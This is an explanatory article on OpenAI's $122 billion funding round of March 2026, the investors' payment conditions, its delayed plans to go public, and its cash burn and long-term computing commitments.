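# OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026 and its plans to go public

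## What kind of company was OpenAI when it raised the money?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026 it closed a private funding round in which investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Ten weeks later it announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (an IPO, or listing), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, as Fortune (2026) reported. The listing has not yet happened. In September Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out listing in 2026, and by early December OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion of a further private round of up to $20 billion and had moved the listing to the first half of 2027, as Faisal wrote in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report.

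When the March round closed, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. Software developers also paid OpenAI to run its models inside their own products through its API, and Codex, a tool that writes software, had over 2 million weekly users. Business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue. An advertising trial had reached a rate of over $100 million a year in less than six weeks. Total revenue was $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year at that rate, six times the rate at the end of 2024. These figures come from the company's own announcement of the round (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had yet to turn a profit in October 2025, according to *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025).

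### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, which created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the subsidiary received a capped claim on future profits instead of ordinary shares. The cap was at first 100 times the sum invested, and contracts set the order in which claimants would be paid, known as a waterfall. To price such a claim, a buyer has to estimate both the company's profits and how much will remain after everyone higher in the order has been paid. Some companies with unusual structures, including partnerships, have gone public, but pension funds and small savers mostly buy ordinary shares, which carry equal rights.

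The terms on which SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion round in March 2025 show how badly investors wanted the old arrangement gone. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had by then recapitalised its for-profit arm (replaced the old claims with new ones). If it had not, the payment would be $10 billion, with some leeway into early 2026. Half of the round therefore depended on the restructuring. In the meantime, SoftBank bought "convertible interest rights", which would become preferred shares in the new company and then, automatically, common stock if that company went public. The contract thus provided for a possible listing a year before the $122 billion round.

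OpenAI began the conversion in late 2024, hoping it would be fairly simple. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left and launched a rival, sued to block it, and former employees and nonprofit leaders asked regulators to stop it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025). The company then dropped its plan to free the for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. Under the revised plan, which board chair Bret Taylor set out in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of dialogue with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

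The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and still controls the company because it appoints the board. The cap on returns was removed. The stakes below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The dollar value for Microsoft is from Fortune (2025), and the last dollar value is calculated on the same basis.

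| Holder, 28 October 2025 | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a set price. Under the warrant, it gets significant extra equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

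OpenAI's description of all these holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock" is a little loose. SoftBank bought preferred shares when it invested again in 2026, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and preferred shares usually carry protections that common stock lacks. The ones it had negotiated in March 2025 came with a "1x liquidation preference", meaning that if the company is sold or wound up, the holder gets its original money back before the owners of common stock get anything. But preferred shares of this kind turn into common stock at a listing, and every share now rises in proportion to the company's value, with no ceiling. A member of the public could then buy the same economic claim that SoftBank or an engineer holds, which was hardly possible under the waterfall.

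Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a conference in Riyadh that week that OpenAI was "finally almost just Normal Co." and could now raise capital "in a much less complex way" (Yahoo Finance, 2025). Altman called an IPO the most likely path. Citing Reuters, Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025) projected a filing by late 2026 at a valuation of about $1 trillion, with trading unlikely to start before 2027. That early guess has held up better than later talk of a September 2026 listing.

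### How a private round works

In a private round, a company sells shares to investors it has chosen, at a price the two sides negotiate. Suppose a chain of bakeries has 80 shares, and its founder, Ana, owns 40 of them. She and an investor agree that the business is worth $80 million before the investment, or $1 million a share. This $80 million is the pre-money valuation. The investor puts in $20 million, and the company creates 20 new shares in return. The company now has 100 shares and a post-money valuation of $100 million, because it owns the same bakeries plus $20 million in cash. Ana's stake has fallen from 50% to 40%, which is called dilution. If the price was fair, she has lost no money, since her 40 shares are still worth $40 million, but she has a smaller percentage of the votes and of any future gains.

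Suppose instead that the investor pays $5 million at signing and promises the other $15 million next year if the chain opens a shop in Paris. Ana can still announce a $20 million round at a $100 million valuation. Committed capital is $20 million and paid-in capital is $5 million. If the Paris shop doesn't open, the company will have issued 5 new shares instead of 20, Ana will own 40 out of 85, or 47%, and the company will have received a quarter of the money it announced.

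OpenAI's $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion raised, so its pre-money valuation is $730 billion. Once all the money is in, the new shares will make up about 14% of the company. This will reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to roughly 22%, if it buys no shares and OpenAI issues no others in the meantime. The same method closely matches SoftBank's forecast for its own stake. SoftBank owned about 11% at the end of 2025, which dilution would cut to 9.4%. Its further $30 billion buys 3.5%, bringing the total to 12.9%, compared with SoftBank's forecast of approximately 13%.

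OpenAI has announced funding rounds before receiving all the money. It announced the $40 billion round on 31 March 2025. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share only on 26 December, two months after the restructuring had met the condition for that payment; co-investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. All of that money arrived, but the 2026 round has a harder condition. $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

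### The earlier rounds

OpenAI's valuation rose to $852 billion in about eighteen months. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the figures for the funding rounds, and Ghaffary gives those for the employee share sale.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Who received the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | OpenAI |
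| March 2025 | Funding round | $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Employee share sale | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former staff |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion post-money | OpenAI |

The rise in the valuation column overstates how fast investors raised their opinion of the business, because each post-money figure includes the money invested or promised in that round. Between March 2025 and March 2026 the post-money valuation rose by $552 billion, of which $122 billion was the new money itself. It is fairer to compare each post-money valuation with the next round's pre-money valuation. By that measure, OpenAI went from $157 billion to $260 billion in the six months to March 2025, a gain of about two thirds, and then more than doubled from $300 billion to $730 billion in the following year.

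In October 2025, OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares they already owned to outside investors, including SoftBank, the venture firm Thrive Capital and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. OpenAI issued no new shares and received no money, unlike in the round a year earlier, which was also for $6.6 billion. In smaller earlier sales, SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of stock in November 2024, according to Barchart, and later another $1 billion from employees at a $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025).

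A price from such a sale is weaker evidence than one from a funding round. Ghaffary notes that the market treats the two as separate. The sellers are individuals who may need cash to buy a house, and their shares may lack the protections that a large investor negotiates. OpenAI had authorised the sale of up to $10.3 billion of shares, but staff sold only about two thirds of that. A person familiar with the deal suggested that staff were confident in the company's future, which is possible, but someone close to the deal would be expected to say so. The values that OpenAI and Microsoft put on their stakes at the restructuring later that month still both implied a total of exactly $500 billion.

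### What a listing adds

In an IPO, a company sells shares to the public through banks, and investors can then trade them on a stock exchange. The company receives the money from new shares. If early investors or staff sell their own shares in the offering, they receive that money. Later trading moves money only between investors.

Going public appeals to OpenAI mainly because it would give the company more possible buyers for its shares. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Axios in October 2025 that OpenAI would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, much of it by borrowing and some by selling shares. Few private investors can provide that much money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the $122 billion round. A listed company can sell shares to pension funds, index funds and anyone with a brokerage account, and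 can sell more later. OpenAI may also have to report publicly even if it doesn't list. Altman said in a December 2025 interview, which Fortune (2025) covered, that the company would "cross all of the shareholder limits" at some point. He presumably meant the US rule that requires a company to report publicly once it has more than a certain number of registered shareholders (generally 2,000), which would give an unlisted company much of the burden of being public without access to public investors.

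A listing also gives the company a share price that changes daily. The four valuations in the table above, spread over eighteen months, were each negotiated privately, and one came from a sale open only to staff. On an exchange, sceptics can influence the price by selling their shares or betting against them. If the price falls, customers, lenders and the staff paid partly in stock will see it.

An IPO lets early shareholders sell their shares for cash without asking OpenAI to organise a buyer, usually after a lock-up of some months in which insiders agree not to sell. In the 2025 sale, only current and former employees with at least two years at the company could sell, which excluded outside investors.

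Before listing, a US company must publish a registration statement, the S-1, with audited figures and a list of risks, and after listing it must report every quarter. As a private company, OpenAI does neither. The newsletter Big Technology pointed out soon after the restructuring that outsiders therefore have to rely on executives' statements to judge whether OpenAI is handling its money responsibly. The figure of $2 billion a month in revenue comes from such a statement. It may well be right, but outsiders have no audited cost figure to compare it with.

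Public companies face closer scrutiny and more regulation, and their founders usually have less influence. Founders tend to dislike these changes, and Altman was openly hesitant about running a public company. When OpenAI announced its filing in June 2026, it said that a listing might "be a while" because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company".

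## Who put up the $122 billion, and on what conditions?

Amazon, SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia promised nine tenths of the money. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, the technology news site GeekWire reported. Other investors had added $12 billion by 31 March, bringing the total to $122 billion. They invested at the same pre-money valuation, so the post-money valuation came to $852 billion.

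The commitments below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Each stake is the commitment divided by $852 billion.

| Investor | Commitment | Stake if everyone pays | Confirmed as paid by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 5.9% | $50 billion |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 3.5% | $30 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 3.5% | Unclear |
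| Microsoft, investment firms, individuals | $12 billion | 1.4% | Unclear |
| Total | $122 billion | 14.3% | At least $80 billion |

### The last $12 billion

SoftBank led the round together with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D.E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, the private equity firm TPG and the fund manager T. Rowe Price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026). The other five leads, Microsoft and every remaining institution together supplied only about $9 billion, or 7% of the total, although lead investors usually set a round's terms and put up much of the money. Microsoft did not disclose how much it invested.

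Individuals supplied the other $3 billion or so by buying shares through their banks. OpenAI had never opened a round to them before. The Next Web saw this as preparation for an IPO, since it gave the company small shareholders who would want the listing to succeed. That may well have been the purpose, but the sale was a poor test of public demand. It made up less than 2.5% of the round, and much larger investors had already agreed on the valuation. US rules also limit most private share sales to people with high incomes or substantial wealth.

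ARK Investment Management, a US fund manager, was to add OpenAI to several of its exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that anyone with a brokerage account can buy and sell during the day. Investors in those funds would then have a small indirect stake in OpenAI.

OpenAI also enlarged its revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion. A group of banks has agreed to lend the company up to that amount when it asks. The facility is separate from the $122 billion, and OpenAI had borrowed nothing from it by the time the round closed.

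### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of preferred shares on 31 March, subject to certain closing conditions, and signed a separate letter about a further $35 billion. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to its shareholders, Amazon had to buy the further shares when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or completed "an initial public offering or direct listing of equity securities in the United States", whichever came first. (In a direct listing, existing shares start trading without a sale of new ones through banks.) The agreement would end if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

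Amazon's letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), sets out the timetable for a listing. OpenAI would notify Amazon after filing a confidential S-1 and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon would then have to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published the S-1, whichever came later, so a confidential filing alone could not force it to pay. The money would normally have reached OpenAI shortly before its shares began to trade.

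The milestone had a shorter timetable, with payment due five business days after OpenAI gave notice of reaching it. Amazon blacked out the milestone's definition before publishing the letter. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that OpenAI had to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that this was wrong. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC. But Altman was talking about contracts that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, not ones in which AGI triggers a payment, so his remark does not settle what the milestone was.

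Amazon's obligation to pay the $35 billion would lapse if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ended. Under that agreement, Amazon would offer services built on OpenAI's models. Amazon also did not have to pay while OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings or had signed a contract to sell itself. Amazon blacked out several other conditions, including two that concern the companies' commercial contracts.

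Calcbench reasonably concluded in May that Amazon was obliged to invest only $15 billion unless OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. But the letter also gave Amazon the right to buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time before a listing, for about $687.69 each, the same price as in its first purchase. If OpenAI had listed at $1 trillion, leaving aside any new shares sold in the IPO, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth about $41 billion. At a listing value of $600 billion, it would still have had to pay $35 billion, for shares worth about $25 billion, though it had the same protection as other holders of these preferred shares if OpenAI issued new stock too cheaply.

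In March, at most $87 billion of the $122 billion was free of Amazon's condition. If the other $35 billion never came, the post-money valuation would be $817 billion ($730 billion plus $87 billion), and investors in the round would hold 10.6% of the company instead of 14.3%.

The smaller figure no longer matters, because Amazon paid in full without waiting for an IPO. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed on 31 July that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain why it didn't wait.

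Under the letter's terms, a planned listing cannot have forced Amazon to pay, because OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft. Amazon probably bought at least the first $13.7 billion of shares voluntarily. If OpenAI had reached the milestone, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares together, but it bought them in at least two parts. This isn't conclusive, because the letter also allowed partial purchases while regulatory approval was pending, and OpenAI might have reached the milestone in July.

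An investor with the right to buy at a fixed price usually does better to wait, in case the price falls. But OpenAI's June filing made waiting less attractive, since Amazon would have had to pay when OpenAI listed anyway, and people then expected that within months. Whatever Amazon's reason for not waiting, OpenAI already had the $35 billion when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, so the delay didn't put that funding at risk.

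### How SoftBank borrowed its share

SoftBank's agreement to invest $30 billion had no such milestone, only customary closing conditions. It set three payments of $10 billion, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. According to SoftBank, a listing could have brought the last two forward.

SoftBank did not have the cash set aside, so on 27 March it signed a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term financing, of up to $40 billion with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the repayment date as 25 March 2027 and lists no collateral. According to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026), it was the largest dollar loan in SoftBank's history, and the size of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI was worrying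 credit rating agencies. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion on the day of its first payment, as recorded in SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and another $10 billion on the day of the second.

In April SoftBank began to replace the loan with bonds. It sold $1.5 billion of dollar bonds and €1.75 billion of euro bonds, partly to repay the banks. The dollar bonds pay between 7.625% and 8.5% a year, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*. The rating agency Standard & Poor's graded the issue BB+, one step below investment grade. Borrowing $30 billion at the 8.25% that SoftBank pays on its five-year dollar bonds would cost about $2.5 billion a year in interest. Shares in a loss-making company rarely pay a dividend, so SoftBank has to find that money elsewhere until it can sell some of its stake or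 borrow against it.

By September SoftBank had drawn $30 billion of the bridge loan, more than its first two payments to OpenAI required, though the agreement also allowed borrowing for general corporate purposes. It then decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). It made the last payment to OpenAI on 1 October with money from foreign-currency bonds issued in September. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's results, confirms that all three payments were complete and that the company had cancelled the rest of the bridge facility. SoftBank has now put $64.6 billion into OpenAI. It no longer risks having to repay the banks in March 2027 whether or not OpenAI has listed, but it borrowed at least the last $10 billion from bondholders instead.

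### What Nvidia has paid

Nvidia's payments are harder to date, because the cash-flow figures in its accounts combine purchases of shares in many companies. In the three months to 26 April, Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on holdings that do not trade on an exchange, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), so it cannot have paid OpenAI the whole $30 billion in cash by then. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) records net additions of $31.0 billion to its private shareholdings over the six months to 26 July. That total could include all $30 billion only if Nvidia had put almost nothing into other private companies.

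*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock, public and private, in the nine months to 25 October. That is more than enough to include a full payment to OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia made one.

These limits also allow a rough estimate of the cash behind the 31 March announcement. Amazon's first purchase was $15 billion, and SoftBank paid $10 billion the next day. Nvidia could have paid at most $18.6 billion, and the other investors at most $12 billion. OpenAI had therefore received no more than about $56 billion, less than half of the announced sum, before Amazon began buying the shares covered by its letter. Most of the rest arrived later, so the commitments had value, but OpenAI couldn't use that money to pay bills that were due before it arrived.

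### Suppliers as investors

Amazon and Nvidia, which promised $80 billion, or about two thirds of the round, are also OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI buys computing from Amazon and relies on Nvidia's chips. Commentators call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

Amazon's investment and its sales contract are openly connected. OpenAI already had a $38 billion agreement to rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On the day of the investment, the companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire. OpenAI also agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, about the output of two large nuclear power stations. Amazon designed the Trainium chip as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. If OpenAI spent the extra $100 billion evenly, it would pay AWS $12.5 billion a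 year, and Amazon's $50 billion would cover the first four years.

Amazon gets more from the deal than cloud revenue. AWS became the only outside cloud provider to sell businesses Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing AI agents, and OpenAI agreed to develop models for Amazon's own products. The investment grew quickly as these plans took shape. In December 2025, *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) still described a potential investment of $10 billion.

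In 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, according to Nvidia. By the summer of 2026 it had also promised up to $105 billion of credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*. This means Nvidia would cover certain payments if the party responsible failed to make them. It would owe nothing otherwise, but it could owe up to three and a half times its share of the March round.

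Microsoft is also both an investor and a supplier. When it loosened its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

Ana's bakeries illustrate why critics object. Suppose a flour mill had made the $20 million investment, and Ana had spent all of it on the mill's flour. If the flour cost $5 million to produce, the mill has spent a net $5 million, reported $20 million of sales and acquired a fifth of the bakeries. Those sales may overstate demand for flour, and other mills might expand in response. The mill may also have agreed too readily that the bakeries were worth $80 million, because it earns back on flour much of what it pays for the shares.

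Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026, so its products cost it about 25 cents for every dollar of sales. If OpenAI spent Nvidia's entire $30 billion on Nvidia chips, they would cost Nvidia about $7.5 billion to supply. In practice, OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies, which buy the chips, and it has other bills.

James Kisner of Water Tower Research, an equity research firm, told Osmonbekov that "if you were really cynical", you could say that Nvidia was generating its own demand. He was more worried that Nvidia would be "double exposed" in a downturn, losing chip sales at the same time as its shares in its customers fell in value.

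The suppliers reply that they are financing orders that would exist anyway. Suppose the mill is working at full capacity and other bakers would buy the flour at the usual price. Then supplying Ana means giving up $20 million of sales to them, and the investment has not created any demand. Whether the investments in OpenAI created demand therefore depends largely on whether Amazon and Nvidia could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

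There is evidence that they could. Futurum's *Amazon Q2 2026* reports that customers had already reserved much of AWS's capacity for 2027 and part of it for 2028. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". He said several large AI developers and many smaller companies were now buying. Colette Kress, who has since become interim chief executive, told analysts in November that Nvidia closely examines a customer's plans and financial strength before helping to finance a data centre.

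These replies are weaker where the other customers also depend on their suppliers' money, because demand that a supplier has helped to fund is less reassuring. The buyers with large commitments for Trainium are OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at about $74 billion at the end of March, according to figures quoted by Calcbench. Nvidia has also invested in both developers.

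Still, Nvidia's investments cannot account for most of its sales. Over the same nine months, it spent $58.1 billion on shares and had revenue of about $294 billion. Even if all that spending had come back as orders, about 80% of revenue would have come from elsewhere. This calculation leaves out Nvidia's loan guarantees and its commitments to rent computing from smaller cloud companies, both of which help customers buy chips without Nvidia buying their shares. It also covers Nvidia's sales to all customers, and the proportion funded by its investments could be much higher for sales to OpenAI alone.

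The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's valuation. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all profit from selling to the company, so they can afford to pay more for its shares than they would as investors alone. SoftBank has no comparable sales, but it already owned about 11% of OpenAI and revalues that stake every quarter, so a higher price for new shares adds to its reported profit on the old ones. Investors outside this group of four supplied less than $12 billion, under a tenth of the round. Their willingness to invest at $852 billion is some evidence for that valuation, but nobody has yet asked investors without such ties to buy OpenAI shares on the scale that a listing would require.

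## How much money does OpenAI need, and what for?

OpenAI expects its cash burn, the amount it pays out beyond what it takes in, to be $45 billion in 2026. The forecast was about $25 billion in May, when commentators were arguing about whether the company had to list quickly. The table shows what outsiders knew then and what they know now. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year.

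| | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest quarter | $5.7 billion (January to March) | $10 billion (July to September) |
| Annualised revenue | About $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | About $50 billion, flat for two months |
| Performance against plan | Reportedly missed revenue and user targets | Annualised revenue about 20% below plan |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter | — | $13.5 billion |
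| Quarterly cash burn | $3.7 billion (January to March) | About $14 billion on average from April to December, on the current forecast |
| Forecast burn for 2026 | About $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Forecast burn for 2027 | — | $40 billion |
| Forecast spending on computing to 2030 | About $600 billion | $750 billion or more |
| Money in hand | Up to $56 billion received from the March round | $130 billion, according to an unnamed source |

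The $2 billion a month is OpenAI's own figure, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). Most of the later figures come from journalists citing unnamed people. The Information first reported the third-quarter revenue in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and both burn forecasts in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published on 1 December. A Chinese summary of the second article, 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), adds the first-quarter burn and the earlier forecast of $25 billion, from February.

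The Financial Times first reported the operating loss, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported that annualised revenue had stopped growing, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The $130 billion figure comes from a source who spoke to Fortune, which published Forlini's article.

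OpenAI's missed revenue targets were in the news in April. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, wrote that the company had missed several monthly targets after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic. Reports also described friction between Altman and Friar over whether OpenAI could pay for its future computing if growth did not pick up. They jointly called those reports "ridiculous". Rolfes took the denial as a sign that the reports were close to the truth, but that inference is weak because executives also deny false reports.

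OpenAI's revenue figures are consistent with each other, even though they come from many sources. The company took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, and it expects almost $13 billion in the fourth. The total is about $35 billion, which matches its forecast for the year.

That revenue forecast is about $5 billion higher than the previous one, while the burn forecast has risen by $20 billion. If revenue roughly equals cash received, OpenAI had planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026 and now plans to spend about $80 billion. The larger burn therefore comes entirely from higher spending.

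### Where the money goes

OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter were about $23.5 billion (revenue plus operating loss), or $2.35 for every dollar of sales. But its operating loss is not the same as its cash burn. If Ana buys a $1 million oven that will last ten years, she burns $1 million at once but records a cost of $100,000 a year. If she pays a baker partly in shares, she records the shares as a cost but spends no cash on them. OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss includes pay in shares and leaves out most of its spending on buildings and equipment that will last for years.

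OpenAI's largest cash costs are computing contracts and hardware development, according to 杨. The company uses computing both to train models and to run them for customers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide what to train.

OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents for much of their work. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese overview of the company's finances. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but chips running a researcher's agents can't serve paying customers at the same time.

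Every answer from ChatGPT also takes chip time. The service passed 100 million paying users in early December, but most of its users pay nothing. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same however many questions they ask, so heavier use can raise OpenAI's costs without raising its revenue. Software developers and some business customers pay according to use, which is one reason the company wants more of them.

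Staff are a smaller but growing expense. Rolfes counted about 4,500 employees in April and reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double that number by the end of the year.

OpenAI has also begun to spend on things it would own. It is developing a chip, code-named Jalapeño, and a consumer device. In July it committed $20 billion to a new data centre project in the US state of Georgia, part of a revived plan to gain more control over its data centres, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026). Over its lifetime, a data centre may cost less to own than to rent, but owning requires more money upfront.

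Outsiders don't yet know how much of the $80 billion goes to each of these uses, which makes it hard to judge how easily the company could cut back. It could postpone the consumer device, hire fewer people, or shrink a training run and accept a weaker model. But it can't stop running ChatGPT for paying customers without losing the revenue they bring in.

OpenAI's high costs come from more than developing advanced AI. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨. OpenAI's operating loss was almost $13 billion larger, and differences in how the two companies count revenue are too small to explain that gap. OpenAI serves far more people who pay nothing, and it is spending on a wider range of products.

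### Why OpenAI books computing years ahead

A company can't buy several gigawatts of computing at short notice. Someone has to find a site, get a power connection, put up the buildings and order the chips. Cloud companies usually pay for this before they receive any rent, often with borrowed money, and their lenders want a customer committed for long enough that the rent will repay the debt. OpenAI therefore has to sign contracts before the data centres exist and before it knows how many customers it will have.

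OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, an American software and cloud company, cover 6 gigawatts of capacity, most of which was still under development in September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026). Even with that capacity and the enlarged AWS contract, OpenAI still said it was very short of computing power.

Other developers also commit to computing capacity far in advance. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. In April, Rolfes had put Anthropic's obligations at about one-twelfth of OpenAI's. That comparison is now out of date, which weakens any argument that only OpenAI had taken on this kind of risk.

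Booking ahead is still risky. If Ana signs a five-year lease on a second kitchen, she owes the rent even if the new customers don't come, but if she waits for them before signing, they may go to a bakery that already has the ovens. Rolfes described OpenAI's obligations as fixed and its revenue as variable, which is broadly right, though big customers can sometimes renegotiate. Oracle, for example, has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, so it would suffer badly if OpenAI stopped paying and might prefer later or smaller payments to none.

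### Why the published totals differ

The press has reported OpenAI's commitments as $600 billion, $1.15 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The figures differ mainly because the smallest is a forecast of spending up to 2030, while the other two are totals of agreements that run for longer.

Estimates of OpenAI's spending depend on the period they cover. Its contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, at $60 billion a year from 2027, according to Rolfes. At that rate, OpenAI would pay from 2027 to 2031. A total of all contracts includes the full $300 billion, but a forecast to 2030 includes only the first four years, or $240 billion.

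| Published total | What it counts | Period | Oracle's part, if paid evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $600 billion | OpenAI's February target for computing | To 2030 | $240 billion |
| About $750 billion | The same forecast, as raised in July | To 2030 | $240 billion |
| About $856 billion | Computing and infrastructure, from a July presentation | 2026 to 2030 | $240 billion |
| $1.15 trillion | Headline value of agreements with seven suppliers | 2025 to 2035 | $300 billion |
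| About $1.4 trillion | Altman's estimate of total commitments in November 2025 | About eight years | $300 billion |

*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) covered the July increase. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal. It is 43% above the February target, but *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) points out that the later figure covers infrastructure as well as computing. Some of the increase may therefore come from a broader definition.

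The $1.15 trillion figure comes from a tally that the investor Tomasz Tunguz published in November 2025 and Rolfes used in April. Rolfes's own chart lists $350 billion for the chipmaker Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for AWS, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for the chipmaker AMD and $22.4 billion for the cloud company CoreWeave. These add up to about $1.25 trillion. The $100 billion difference matches the February expansion of the AWS contract, which the older total doesn't include.

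Neither version is a total of what OpenAI must pay. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement in gigawatts and gave no price, so the $350 billion is an estimate. The $100 billion listed for Nvidia is what Nvidia said in 2025 it might invest in OpenAI as the partnership's data centres opened. Some spending may also be counted twice, because a cloud company that buys chips to serve OpenAI recovers their cost through the rent OpenAI pays.

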